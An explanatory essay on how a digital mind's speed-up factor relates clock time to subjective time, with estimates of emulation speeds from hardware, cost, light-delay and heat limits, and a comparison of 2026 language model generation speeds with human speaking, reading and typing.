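# Subjective time for digital minds: how running faster than human thought changes the value of future outcomes

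## What it means for a mind to run faster than a human

Digital minds are minds that exist as software running on a computer. Philosophers have written about them for decades, though there is no agreed example yet. A human brain works at about the same pace all its life, but a program's speed depends on the computer running it, so a digital mind on fast enough hardware could go through centuries of thought and feeling in one calendar year.

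Differences in mental speed make possible futures harder to compare. People measure how long a life, a pain or a golden age lasts by the calendar, which works well enough for humans because their minds all run at roughly the same pace. When minds differ greatly in speed, they can have very different amounts of experience in the same calendar time. The value of an outcome can then change by a factor of a thousand or more, depending on whether one counts calendar time or the amount of experience.

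### Digital minds and emulations

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defines a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) instead identifies digital minds by traits an outsider can observe, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they experience anything. Caviola and Saad's narrower definition is more useful for questions about a mind's welfare, which depends mostly on what the mind experiences.

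The clearest example is an emulation (also called an upload or an "em"), a digital mind made by copying how a particular brain works. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe one possible method in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them finely enough to capture every neuron and connection. They combine the resulting map with theories of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, then run the emulation on a powerful computer. If this works, the program has the essential functions of the original brain and can live in a virtual world or control a robot body.

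An emulation produces its answers through the same internal causes as the brain it copies. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. Each event inside an emulation also has a counterpart in the brain, so one can ask how much sooner it happens in the emulation, which isn't possible for the diary model because its internal events have no such counterparts.

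Nobody has emulated a human brain. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes an earlier model with 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, but size is a poor guide to progress because nobody has a human wiring diagram to put into such a model. Whether anyone has emulated even a fruit fly's brain is disputed. The Decoder, in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, reported that the company Eon Systems had connected an emulated fly brain of over 125,000 neurons to a virtual body, but had not released the new part of the work. After a later wave of online fly-brain stunts, Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, wrote that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious. The Allen Institute's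 *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

Today's AI systems are not emulations, and whether any of them has experiences is an open question. Over a decade ago, Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote that people widely agreed that the AI systems of the time had no moral status. Shiller is more guarded about present systems. He thinks they matter morally only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some way that isn't obvious. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 4.5% chance that one would exist by 2025, and a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030. The survey asked only about systems with at least roughly human capacity for welfare, which lowers the estimates, but it probably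 over-represented people who take digital minds seriously, which would raise them.

### Clock time, subjective time and the speed-up factor

A computer simulates a brain in small steps, each covering, say, 0.1 milliseconds of the brain's activity. At each step, it calculates every neuron's next state and delivers signals from the neurons that have fired. If the computer takes 0.1 milliseconds to compute each step, the simulated brain runs at biological speed, and if it takes 0.001 milliseconds, the brain runs a hundred times faster. The sequence of states is the same either way. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that models of digital computation identify a computation by its steps and don't specify how long a step takes.

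Neuroscientists have already run the same model of brain tissue both faster and slower than biology. The model, a standard test case, represents one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. An early attempt on SpiNNaker, a computer built for simulating neurons, ran 20 times slower than biology. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, ran the model 22.7 times faster than biology on four commercial AI processors, or about 450 times faster than the SpiNNaker run. This comparison gives no estimate of how fast a digital person would think, because the simulation code also differed and a patch of cortex is not a mind.

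Four definitions follow from this.

- **Clock time**, or objective time, is time as an ordinary clock beside the mind measures it.
- **Subjective time** measures how much mental life a mind goes through.
- A **subjective year** is the amount of mental life a human goes through in one calendar year.
- The **speed-up factor**, *k*, is the number of seconds of human-equivalent thought that a mind goes through in one second of clock time.

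For an emulation of a human brain running at a steady rate,

subjective time = *k* × clock time.

A human has a *k* of 1. Engineers who simulate neural tissue usually quote the inverse, the "real-time factor", which is computing time divided by biological time. Schöfmann and colleagues report 0.044 for their fastest run, and one divided by 0.044 is about 22.7. If the rate varies, one adds up *k* over the interval:

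subjective time = ∫ *k*(*t*) d*t*.

An emulation that runs at *k* = 1,000 for six months and is then switched off for six months goes through 500 subjective years, since *k* is zero during the pause. This is correct as a measure of processing, but it is less clear whether it is correct as a measure of experience. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* repeats Shiller's puzzle about a computation that is paused for 1,000 years halfway through an experience. Does the experience stretch across the gap, or does the subject feel nothing during it? Anyone who thinks consciousness depends partly on physical timing will not take for granted that the pause adds no subjective time.

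Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of an upload running at 1,000 times human speed. One second of clock time is then about 17 minutes of subjective time. If the upload watches the physical world through a camera, the world seems slowed by a factor of a thousand. The upload finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while a dropped coffee mug is still falling. (A fall from table height takes about 0.4 seconds, or between six and seven subjective minutes, which is little time for a newspaper.) If a human takes three seconds to say a sentence, the upload waits 50 subjective minutes to hear all of it. At a million times human speed, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky think is physically possible, a subjective year passes every 31 seconds.

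A fast mind sees events in slow motion only when it observes the physical world. In a virtual world that runs at the mind's own pace, a dropped mug appears to fall at normal speed. Even a mind that observes the physical world all day need not feel that time drags, just as humans do not usually feel that trees grow slowly. Mogensen points out in *Welfare and Felt Duration* that time will seem to pass neither quickly nor slowly to any mind perceiving the world as it usually does, if it seems to pass at any rate at all.

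### A faster mind and a distorted sense of time

Running faster than a human is mostly different from the familiar experience of time slowing down. Someone who believes it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two is simply mistaken. Stimulants can make thoughts race, so that more time seems to have passed than really has, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that even cocaine changes the speed of the brain's basic computations much. They think the drug more likely makes the brain jump sooner from one thought to the next, spending less time on each. IAI's *Our experience of time is just as foundational as the physics* contrasts a boring hour in a waiting room, which drags, with an hour of conversation, which passes quickly. There is no reason to think the neurons ran faster in the waiting room, so *k* stays at about 1 for both hours.

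It is harder to tell whether a mind runs faster in danger. Mogensen cites a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour, and who felt that the few seconds before the car stopped lasted five minutes. Taken literally, and assuming the stop took four seconds, that would be a *k* of 75, which is not credible for neurons. Mogensen also discusses the philosophers Arstila and Phillips, who hold that conscious thought speeds up in an emergency and that outside events seem slow by comparison. Most of the people Noyes and Kletti interviewed about such moments reported faster thinking. But perception doesn't seem to speed up. Stetson and colleagues tested people during frightening free falls and found no improvement in their ability to see rapid events. So an emergency may speed up part of a mind for a few seconds, whereas faster hardware speeds up everything in an upload, including whatever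 processes produce the sense of time.

**Felt duration** is how long an experience feels while it is happening, and **judged duration** is how long the subject believes it lasted. Mogensen describes someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes before, during and ever after that it lasted no more than five. The belief makes her no better off, since she still had six minutes of pain. If anything besides clock time makes a pain longer in a way that matters, it must be something about the experience rather than a belief about its length.

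Psychologists have some evidence that how fast time seems to pass is distinct from how long people judge an interval to be. Droit-Volet and Wearden, among others, found that reports of time passing quickly or slowly were unrelated to people's estimates of how long a sound lasted, for sounds of up to half a minute. A relationship did appear for longer durations. The evidence is limited because most experiments on time perception ask people to estimate length, and so study judged duration. People also confuse the two. Someone who says an evening flew by may only have been surprised by how late it was.

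A single wait can have four different lengths. Suppose an emulation at *k* = 1,000 waits one second of clock time for a human to press a key. In subjective time, the wait lasts 17 minutes. The emulation is bored, so it feels like half an hour, but when asked afterwards, the emulation guesses ten minutes. *k* relates only the first two figures. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use "subjective time" for the rate of mental processing and explicitly distinguish it from how fast time seems to pass, while Mogensen uses "subjective duration" for felt duration.

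### Relativity and the subject's own clock

Special relativity might seem to rule out measuring time by clocks. Observers in relative motion disagree about how much time separates two events, so perhaps there is no objective duration to count. A commenter in Tomasik's (2011) forum thread *Sentience and clock speed* argued similarly that totals of subjective time are the same for everyone, whereas totals of "objective" time depend on the point of reference.

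Mogensen has a short answer. One can identify the objective duration of an experience with its **proper time**, the time shown by an ideal clock that travels with the subject. For a subject moving at speed *v*(*t*) relative to some observer far from strong gravity, the proper time is

τ = ∫ √(1 − *v*(*t*)²/*c*²) d*t*,

where *t* is the observer's time and *c* is the speed of light. Different observers put different speeds and times into the formula and get the same τ. They all agree on how long a pain lasted by the sufferer's own clock, even if their own clocks showed something else.

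If an emulation with *k* = 1,000 travels on a spacecraft at 60% of the speed of light for ten years of Earth time, the clock on board advances eight years and the emulation experiences 8,000 subjective years. Its *k* stays the same because the motion slows the processor and the onboard clock equally relative to Earth. The choice between clock time and subjective time therefore has to rest on something other than relativity. For computers that stay on Earth, time dilation is far too small to matter.

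### Where time enters a valuation

Welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. A valenced experience is one that feels good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. Pure time preference means giving welfare less weight only because it comes later.

A mind's speed can affect the value of an outcome in three ways. First, it changes how long experiences last in subjective time. A headache that lasts one clock hour takes up about 42 subjective days in a mind at *k* = 1,000. Bostrom and Yudkowsky formulate, but don't argue for, a principle on which the 42 days are what counts, while Mogensen rejects the idea that how long a pain feels is what matters. Second, speed changes how far away future outcomes are. A reward due in one calendar year is 1,000 subjective years away for the same mind, which makes a difference to anyone who discounts later welfare. Third, speed changes how much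 subjective time passes before an external event. If a data centre will fail in ten years, a community of minds at *k* = 1,000 has 10,000 subjective years to live, and perhaps to find a way to prevent the failure.

Three cases, each lasting ten calendar years, make the differences easy to calculate. In case A, one digital mind runs at 1,000 times human speed. In case B, 1,000 digital minds run at human speed. In case C, there is one human. The simplest assumption is that the digital minds are emulations of humans, which gives *k* a clear meaning.

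| Case | Clock years, summed over minds | Subjective years, summed over minds |
|---|---|---|
| A: one digital mind, *k* = 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| B: 1,000 digital minds, *k* = 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| C: one human, *k* = 1 | 10 | 10 |

B totals 10,000 clock years because 1,000 minds each live through the same ten calendar years, and a total over minds counts those years once for each mind. A has the same number of clock years as C and the same number of subjective years as B.

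A and B also differ in how they reach 10,000 subjective years. They have the same throughput, which is the total amount of thinking all the copies do per unit of clock time, but A has 1,000 times the serial speed, which is the rate at which a single chain of thought advances. The mind in A can therefore spend its nine-thousandth year on a problem it started in its first, while each mind in B has at most ten years to work on anything.

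## Estimating the speed of brain emulations

Case A assumes a speed-up factor, *k*, of 1,000. Nobody can measure *k* for a human emulation yet, and published estimates range from far below human speed to a billion times human speed. They differ so widely partly because some people estimated how fast a computer could run a brain, while others estimated how fast anyone would pay to run one.

### Comparing neurons with electronics

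The simplest way to estimate an emulation's speed is to compare the parts of a brain with the parts of a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an early technical study of what emulation would require, takes 100 metres per second as the speed of a signal along a fast nerve fibre. Light travels at 300 million metres per second, three million times as fast. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, while the fastest laboratory transistors switch in about a picosecond, a billionth of that time. If thinking sped up by the same ratios, an emulation would think millions or billions of times faster than a human.

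At most, these ratios put a ceiling on *k*. A transistor doesn't do the work of a neuron. To advance one simulated neuron by one step, a processor has to fetch the neuron's state from memory, do some arithmetic, write the result back and send any spike (the brief electrical pulse by which a neuron signals) to thousands of other neurons, many of them on other chips. If a simulation takes *S* steps per simulated second, and the computer needs *T* seconds of clock time for each step, then

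*k* = 1 / (*S* × *T*).

The fastest run by Schöfmann and colleagues, at 22.7 times biological speed, shows how large *T* can be. If the run used the usual time step of 0.1 milliseconds, *S* is 10,000 and each step took about 4.4 microseconds, long enough for a picosecond transistor to switch more than four million times.

*S* depends on how much biological detail the simulation includes. The second and third columns below come from Sandberg and Bostrom. The fourth is the peak speed of the supercomputer El Capitan, 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, divided by the third. The last applies the formula above to an imaginary computer that finishes every step in a nanosecond.

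| What the simulation tracks | Steps per simulated second | Operations per second at *k* = 1 | *k* on El Capitan | *k* at one nanosecond per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10² | 10¹⁵ | 1,740 | 10⁷ |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 1.7 | 10⁶ |
| Electrical activity inside each neuron | 10⁴ | 10²² | 0.00017 | 10⁵ |
| Distribution of protein complexes | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | 10³ |
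| Single molecules | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 1.7 × 10⁻²⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |

(In the second row, Sandberg and Bostrom's factors multiply to 10¹⁹ rather than the 10¹⁸ they list, but this matters little in a range this wide.) Nobody knows which row describes a faithful emulation. For this reason, Zanichelli and colleagues still called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" 17 years later. Until someone settles the question, even perfect knowledge of electronics would leave *k* uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

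### Counting clock cycles

Jacob Cannell made a more specific estimate in 2011. Neurons can fire at most about 1,000 times per second, so he treated one second of human thought as about 1,000 ticks of the brain's clock. He then supposed that circuits modelled closely on the brain could do the work of one tick in one clock cycle. With a clock running at a billion cycles per second,

*k* = 10⁹ / 10³ = 10⁶.

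He reaches a billion by changing both numbers. A denser, more parallel design simulates a second of thought in 100 cycles instead of 1,000, and the clock runs at 100 billion cycles per second instead of one billion. This gives *k* = 10¹¹ / 10² = 10⁹, or about 32 subjective years per second of clock time.

The weak point in Cannell's estimate is the number of cycles per second of thought. On a chip with a billion cycles per second, each biological second of Schöfmann and colleagues' run would take 44 million cycles, or 44,000 times Cannell's figure. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cannell, who had in mind hardware with separate circuitry for every part of the brain, so that neurons don't have to share a processor. But his estimate of a millionfold speedup depends on such hardware, and nobody has built it for a human brain.

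The estimate of a billion is much harder to defend. If 100 cycles cover a second of thought, each cycle covers ten milliseconds, which is long enough for a neuron to fire several times. The hardware could no longer follow individual spikes in sequence. It would have to run something like the model in the first row of the table, which averages over groups of neurons and might lose a person's memories and character.

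### How fast brain simulations run today

Existing simulations have measured speeds, though they are not emulations. Sandberg and Bostrom collected several from the 2000s. One team simulated 16 large neurons of the cerebellum, with input from 244,000 smaller ones, and needed two and a half hours for two seconds of activity, which is 4,500 times slower than biology. Another simulated eight million very simple neurons at a tenth of biological speed. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 27 processors, and one simulated second took 50 days. He couldn't store the connections, so his program regenerated them whenever it needed them.

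Slow brain simulations are weak evidence that fast ones are impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that researchers usually choose the largest model that fits on their machine, simulate the few seconds they need and accept the wait. A smaller model could run faster on the same machine, until communication between processors limited its speed. They expected even early human emulations to run close to human speed, but allowed that a shortage of computing power would make them slower.

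The fastest measured simulations at human scale still run much slower than the brain. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. One second of biological time took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired about seven times per second on average, and 118.8 seconds when they fired about 30 times per second, because the computer had more spikes to deliver. These times give a *k* of 0.015 and 0.008. At the faster speed, a subjective day would take more than two months.

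Simulations of small patches of cortex run much faster than the human-scale one. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, ran a full-scale model of a local cortical circuit faster than real time on a single conventional computer node. They wanted this speed to study learning and development, which take hours or days. Schöfmann and colleagues' simulation ran at 22.7 times real time, so a simulated day would take little more than an hour. The human-scale simulation has about a million times as many neurons as Schöfmann and colleagues' and runs at about 1/1,500 of the speed.

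Communication explains part of the drop. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a simulation of the same size on 14,012 graphics processors. The processors advance together, so the slowest one sets the pace. Each processor's memory limits how many neurons it can hold, so the model has to be spread over more processors, and more spikes have to travel between them. *OACM* (2026) proposes a way for the processors in large simulations to communicate asynchronously.

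Communication hardware also improves slowly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips only 1.4-fold. Going from a *k* of 1/65 to the 1,000 of case A requires a 65,000-fold speed-up. At these rates, that would take about 20 years if processing speed were the only limit, or about 66 if bandwidth between chips were. Both figures assume the same size of machine and no better software, so they mainly show how much the estimate depends on the bottleneck.

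More biological detail would make emulations slower. *CerebroSim* reports a simulation of the mouse cortex with nine million detailed neurons on 145,728 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer, or about 62 neurons per node. The human-scale simulation on graphics processors held about 25 million simple neurons per node, about 400,000 times as many. Because the machines differ, this ratio is only a rough guide to how much more hardware detailed neurons need.

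Learning would add to the computing requirements. Zanichelli and colleagues leave long-term changes in synapses out of their hardware estimates, and note that the resulting emulations could not form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom liken a mind without such changes to a patient with severe amnesia. A mind meant to live through 10,000 subjective years, like the one in case A, would need these synaptic changes.

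An average speed can also hide slow moments. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) distinguishes a simulation that finishes on time overall from one that handles every spike within its own time step. Neurons tend to fire in waves, so a simulation that is only on time overall falls behind during busy steps and catches up during quiet ones. The average is enough for adding up subjective years, but the slow moments could matter when an emulation is holding a conversation or controlling a robot body.

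### Why a faster mind costs more

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out what a society of competing emulations, or ems, would be like. He expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, for speeds from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed.

The reason is that a brain's work divides easily. A processor that looks after 1,000 neurons updates them one after another. If 1,000 processors take one neuron each, every step takes about a thousandth as long. The hardware costs 1,000 times as much per clock second, but the cost per subjective second is unchanged. The same result appears in the cost formula that Sandberg and Bostrom give for simulating one second of biological time in fixed steps:

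cost = *c*ᵤ*N*/*dt* + *c*ₚ*FNp*.

Here *N* is the number of neurons, *dt* the length of a step, *F* the firing rate and *p* the number of synapses per neuron, while *c*ᵤ and *c*ₚ are the amounts of computation needed to update a neuron and deliver a spike. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, one spike per second and 10,000 synapses per neuron, each neuron needs 10,000 updates and 10,000 spike deliveries per simulated second. The computation per simulated second doesn't depend on *k*, so the computation per clock second is *k* times as much.

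Better software could reduce the computation needed at every speed. An event-driven simulation computes only when a spike arrives, instead of updating everything at every step. Zanichelli and colleagues think this could reduce computation by a couple of orders of magnitude, though the reduction is smaller in dense networks where many neurons fire at once.

The cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed only while the work can be divided among more processors. Once every neuron, or every piece of a neuron, has its own processor, adding more no longer helps. Any further speedup has to come from faster circuits, which use more energy per operation. On an ordinary chip, a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage, so 20% more voltage means 44% more energy per operation.

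Hanson expects ems to use reversible hardware, which recovers most of the energy in each operation instead of turning it into heat. Such hardware wastes less when it runs slowly. Suppose a device costs *r* per second to rent and performs *s* operations per second, and the energy for each operation costs *es*, rising in proportion to speed. Each operation then costs

*r*/*s* + *es*,

which is lowest when the two terms are equal. This matches Hanson's claim that ems would spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling. At ten times the cheapest speed, each operation costs about five times the minimum. As long as the work still divides, it is cheaper to buy more devices than to push each one harder.

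### Why very slow minds stop saving money

Slowing an em down saves computing power but not memory, because a slow mind has as much to remember as a fast one. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains how Hanson used this to find the slowest speed worth choosing. If memory costs *m* per clock second and computing costs *c* per clock second at human speed, the total is

*m* + *ck*.

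The two costs are equal at *k* = *m*/*c*. At ten times that speed, halving the speed saves 45% of the total. At *m*/*c*, it saves 25%, and at a tenth of *m*/*c* it saves less than 5%, so there is little reason to go slower.

Hanson used hardware prices and estimates of the brain's memory and computation to put this slowest speed between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁶ of human speed, with a middle estimate of 10⁻¹⁰. An em running at the middle estimate since the beginning of the universe would have experienced a little over one subjective year. At the top of the range, it would have experienced nearly 14,000 years, not the thousand that Grace gives. If the em economy lasted 1,000 calendar years, an em at the middle estimate would experience about three seconds of it.

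The estimate depends on which kind of memory the em uses. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that one modern graphics processor could do the arithmetic for a mouse brain at biological speed, but the brain needs one to two terabytes of memory and the processor has only 288 gigabytes. Holding the brain would therefore take four to seven processors. Memory is then already the larger constraint at *k* = 1, so running more slowly saves little. An extremely slow em would need to keep most of its data in cheaper storage, which it could do because it would seldom need any given piece.

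Cases A and B also need different amounts of memory. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a human spiking network takes 8,000 terabytes to store. One mind at *k* = 1,000 (case A) needs that amount, while 1,000 minds at *k* = 1 (case B) need eight million terabytes, unless they can share some of it. Both cases need about 10²¹ operations per second, so A's hardware costs less per subjective year, provided that cost is still proportional to speed at *k* = 1,000. However, B's minds can run on slower machines in separate buildings, which makes B easier to build in that respect.

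### Why Hanson's typical speed is 1,000

Within the range where hardware cost is proportional to speed, a subjective hour of an emulation's work costs about the same at any speed. The choice of speed therefore depends on other factors, and Hanson estimates that a typical emulation would run at about 1,000 times human speed.

Distance is one pressure on em speed, because two ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time. For ems at *k* = 1,000, Hanson puts the greatest distance at 15 kilometres. A round trip at the speed of light then takes 0.1 milliseconds, or a tenth of a subjective second. The distance shrinks in proportion to speed, so ems at *k* = 10,000 would have to live within 1.5 kilometres of each other, and ems spread across a large city could no longer all meet comfortably.

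The other pressure on speed is the pace of change. Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he estimates that an em's useful career lasts perhaps a subjective century, which takes about five weeks at *k* = 1,000. A much slower em's job would change beyond recognition before its career ended. Managers and programmers would tend to run faster than other workers, and retired ems much slower.

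These reasons depend on a particular economy. The typical speed could be very different with strict limits on copying, slower growth, or a society whose members didn't need to meet. Hanson's figure of 1,000 is therefore a poor guide to what a government or a charity would choose if it ran minds for their own benefit.

### Light delay and heat

At *k* = 10⁶, light travels 300 metres in one subjective second. At *k* = 10⁹, it travels 30 centimetres. (Cannell gives 300 centimetres for the latter, which is ten times too large. He also says light travels three centimetres per cycle of a 100-gigahertz clock, but the correct distance is three millimetres.) Anything more than a few of these lengths away is slow to reach, even if it is on the other side of the mind's own computer.

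Sandberg and Bostrom work out how large that computer can be. A signal on a fast fibre takes about a millisecond to cross the brain. If an emulation at human speed is to have no longer delays than this, its processors must be within 300 kilometres of each other. For a faster emulation, one divides by *k*:

| *k* | Greatest distance between processors | Greatest distance for a meeting |
|---|---|---|
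| 1 | 300 km | 15,000 km |
| 1,000 | 300 m | 15 km |
| 10⁶ | 30 cm | 15 m |
| 10⁹ | 0.3 mm | 1.5 cm |

Cannell thought that the core of a mind at *k* = 10⁹ would have to fit inside a desktop computer. That is far too large for a mind that works like a human brain, because a signal would take about a subjective second to cross the box. The table's limit of 0.3 millimetres is somewhat too strict, because many nerve fibres are much slower than 100 metres per second and engineers could place neurons that communicate quickly next to each other. Still, nobody knows how to build the technology to fit a whole human mind into even a few millimetres.

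Heat makes the size limit harder to meet. A computer's power use rises in proportion to *k*, while the surface area through which it can lose heat is proportional to the square of its width. If the width has to shrink as 1/*k*, the heat passing through each square metre of surface rises as *k*³.

Suppose engineers match the energy efficiency of the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. At *k* = 1,000, the emulation uses 20 kilowatts and can spread over 300 metres, so cooling it is easy. At *k* = 10⁶, it uses 20 megawatts in a box 30 centimetres wide. That is about 37 megawatts per square metre, more than half of what the sun's surface emits. Pumping coolant through the box would help, and Hanson imagines cities with half their volume devoted to cooling pipes, but pipes take up space that the processors need. Reversible hardware would produce less heat, though it loses this advantage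 as it speeds up.

With present technology, emulating a brain would take far more than 20 watts. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a machine with 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough to run one spiking network at about human speed, to need tens of megawatts. At that efficiency, case A would need tens of gigawatts, the output of dozens of large power stations. A single mind at *k* = 10⁶ would need tens of terawatts, roughly as much as humanity uses.

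### The estimates compared

A *k* of 1,000 is a reasonable working figure for a mature technology. It is far faster than any human-scale simulation so far and would need much more efficient computers, but neither light delay nor heat rules it out. Both constraints become severe near a *k* of a million, so reaching that speed would require very good hardware and a way to emulate the brain without much biological detail. A *k* of a billion is not credible for a mind that works like a human brain.

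| Estimate | *k* | Main assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of signal speeds | at most 3 × 10⁶ | Signal travel is the only source of delay | Time spent on computing and memory access |
| Ratio of switching speeds | at most 10⁹ | One transistor switching replaces one neuron firing | A neuron's update takes many operations |
| Cannell, first estimate | 10⁶ | 1,000 cycles per second of thought, at 10⁹ cycles per second | Finer time steps, or many cycles per step |
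| Cannell, second estimate | 10⁹ | 100 cycles per second of thought, at 10¹¹ cycles per second | A need to follow individual spikes; light delay; heat |
| Hanson, typical speed | 1,000 | Ems compete in dense cities with a fast-growing economy | Different laws, growth rates or reasons for running ems |
| Hanson, top of the proportional range | 10⁶ | The work still divides among more processors | Slow communication, or energy costs that rise earlier |
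| Grace, slowest worthwhile speed | 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁶ | Memory and computing keep roughly their present price ratio | A large change in either price, or a need for fast memory |
| *Digital Twin Brain*, measured | 0.008 to 0.015 | Simple neurons are detailed enough | A need for more detail (lower), or better hardware (higher) |
| Schöfmann and colleagues, measured | 22.7 | A patch of cortex is a guide to a whole brain | Communication across a million times as many neurons |

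## Estimating the speed of AI systems that are not copies of brains

Unlike emulations, language models (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) can be timed. They usually write dozens of times faster than people speak, and the fastest write over a thousand times faster. These multiples are not necessarily values of *k*, because *k* measures human-equivalent thought, and a model's writing speed may be a poor guide to how much thought or experience it has.

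### How a language model writes

Given some text, a language model calculates how likely each possible next token is. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The software running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run needs the token from the run before, so the runs must happen in order, although extra processors can share the work within each run.

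On most chips, fetching data is the slowest part of a run. AI Central's *Cerebras* explains that for every token, the processor must fetch the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, from memory. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, running at 70 tokens per second on a server with eight graphics processors. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, so the server must read 9,800 gigabytes per second.

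Once a processor has fetched some parameters, it can apply them to many conversations before fetching more. Suppose that reading all the parameters takes ten milliseconds and each conversation adds 0.1 milliseconds of other work. With *n* conversations,

tokens per second for each user = 1,000 / (10 + 0.1*n*).

A single user gets 99 tokens per second, while a hundred users at once get 50 each, or 5,000 in total. Serial speed halves but throughput rises fiftyfold, so each token costs about a fiftieth as much to produce.

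Engineers can sometimes get several tokens out of one run by using a technique called speculative decoding. A small, fast predictor proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single run. The large model can process these tokens in parallel because they are already available, just as it can with the tokens in a prompt. This is also why models read much faster than they write. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* lists an optional module for speculative decoding in a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

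### From tokens to multiples of human speed

An English token averages about three-quarters of a word. A model that generates 100 tokens per second therefore writes 75 words per second, or 4,500 per minute. People speak at about 150 words per minute, so the model writes about 30 times as fast as a person speaks.

How many times faster a model is than a person depends on the human activity used for comparison. If people read silently at 240 words per minute and type at 40, the same model writes about 19 times as fast as they read and 112 times as fast as they type. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the first compares a model's writing with a person's reading and the second mostly measures how fast people move their fingers.

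Comparing finished tasks often gives a smaller multiple, because many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model running at 100 tokens per second generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 300-word answer of 400 tokens. It finishes in 104 seconds. A person who already knows what to write types the answer in seven and a half minutes, so the model is about four times as fast. If the person first has to think for half an hour, the model is about 22 times as fast.

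### Generation speeds in late 2026

The August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro generates 78.1 tokens per second, an ordinary speed for a large model. The fastest services run on specialized chips, especially those from Cerebras, which makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer and puts the memory beside the processing circuits. In February 2026, according to AI Central, OpenAI's small coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark ran at over 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras chips.

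By August, Cerebras was also running much more capable models at high speed. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, reports up to 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models. Er puts this at 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Fable 5 and five times that of Opus 4.8 in fast mode, which implies about 68 tokens per second for Fable 5 and 150 for Opus 4.8. Cerebras (2026) claims over 4,400 tokens per second per user for its new CS-4 system, but this is for GPT-OSS-120B, which has less than a tenth of the parameters of DeepSeek V4 Pro. In October, Lagonsin (2026), in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*, reported that Cerebras and the cloud company Gimlet were aiming for up to 3,000 tokens per second.

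The table uses the same human speeds as before.

| System | Tokens per second | Multiple of speech | Multiple of silent reading | Multiple of typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, implied by Er's comparison | 68 | 20 | 13 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August 2026 | 78.1 | 23 | 15 | 88 |
| Opus 4.8, fast mode, implied by Er's comparison | 150 | 45 | 28 | 169 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, August 2026 | up to 750 | 225 | 141 | 844 |
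| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, February 2026 | over 1,000 | 300 | 188 | 1,125 |
| GPT-OSS-120B on the CS-4, August 2026 | over 4,400 | 1,320 | 825 | 4,950 |

Cerebras sells the hardware behind the last three rows, so independent measurements would be more convincing. The usual measure also leaves out the wait before a reply begins. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* counts tokens per second only after the first piece of the reply has arrived. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* found that this wait grows with the length of the prompt, and that for two GPT-5.6 models each extra prompt token adds more delay than the one before. If a model takes four seconds to start replying and then writes 1,500 tokens at 750 per second, the user has the full reply after six seconds, an average of 250 tokens per second.

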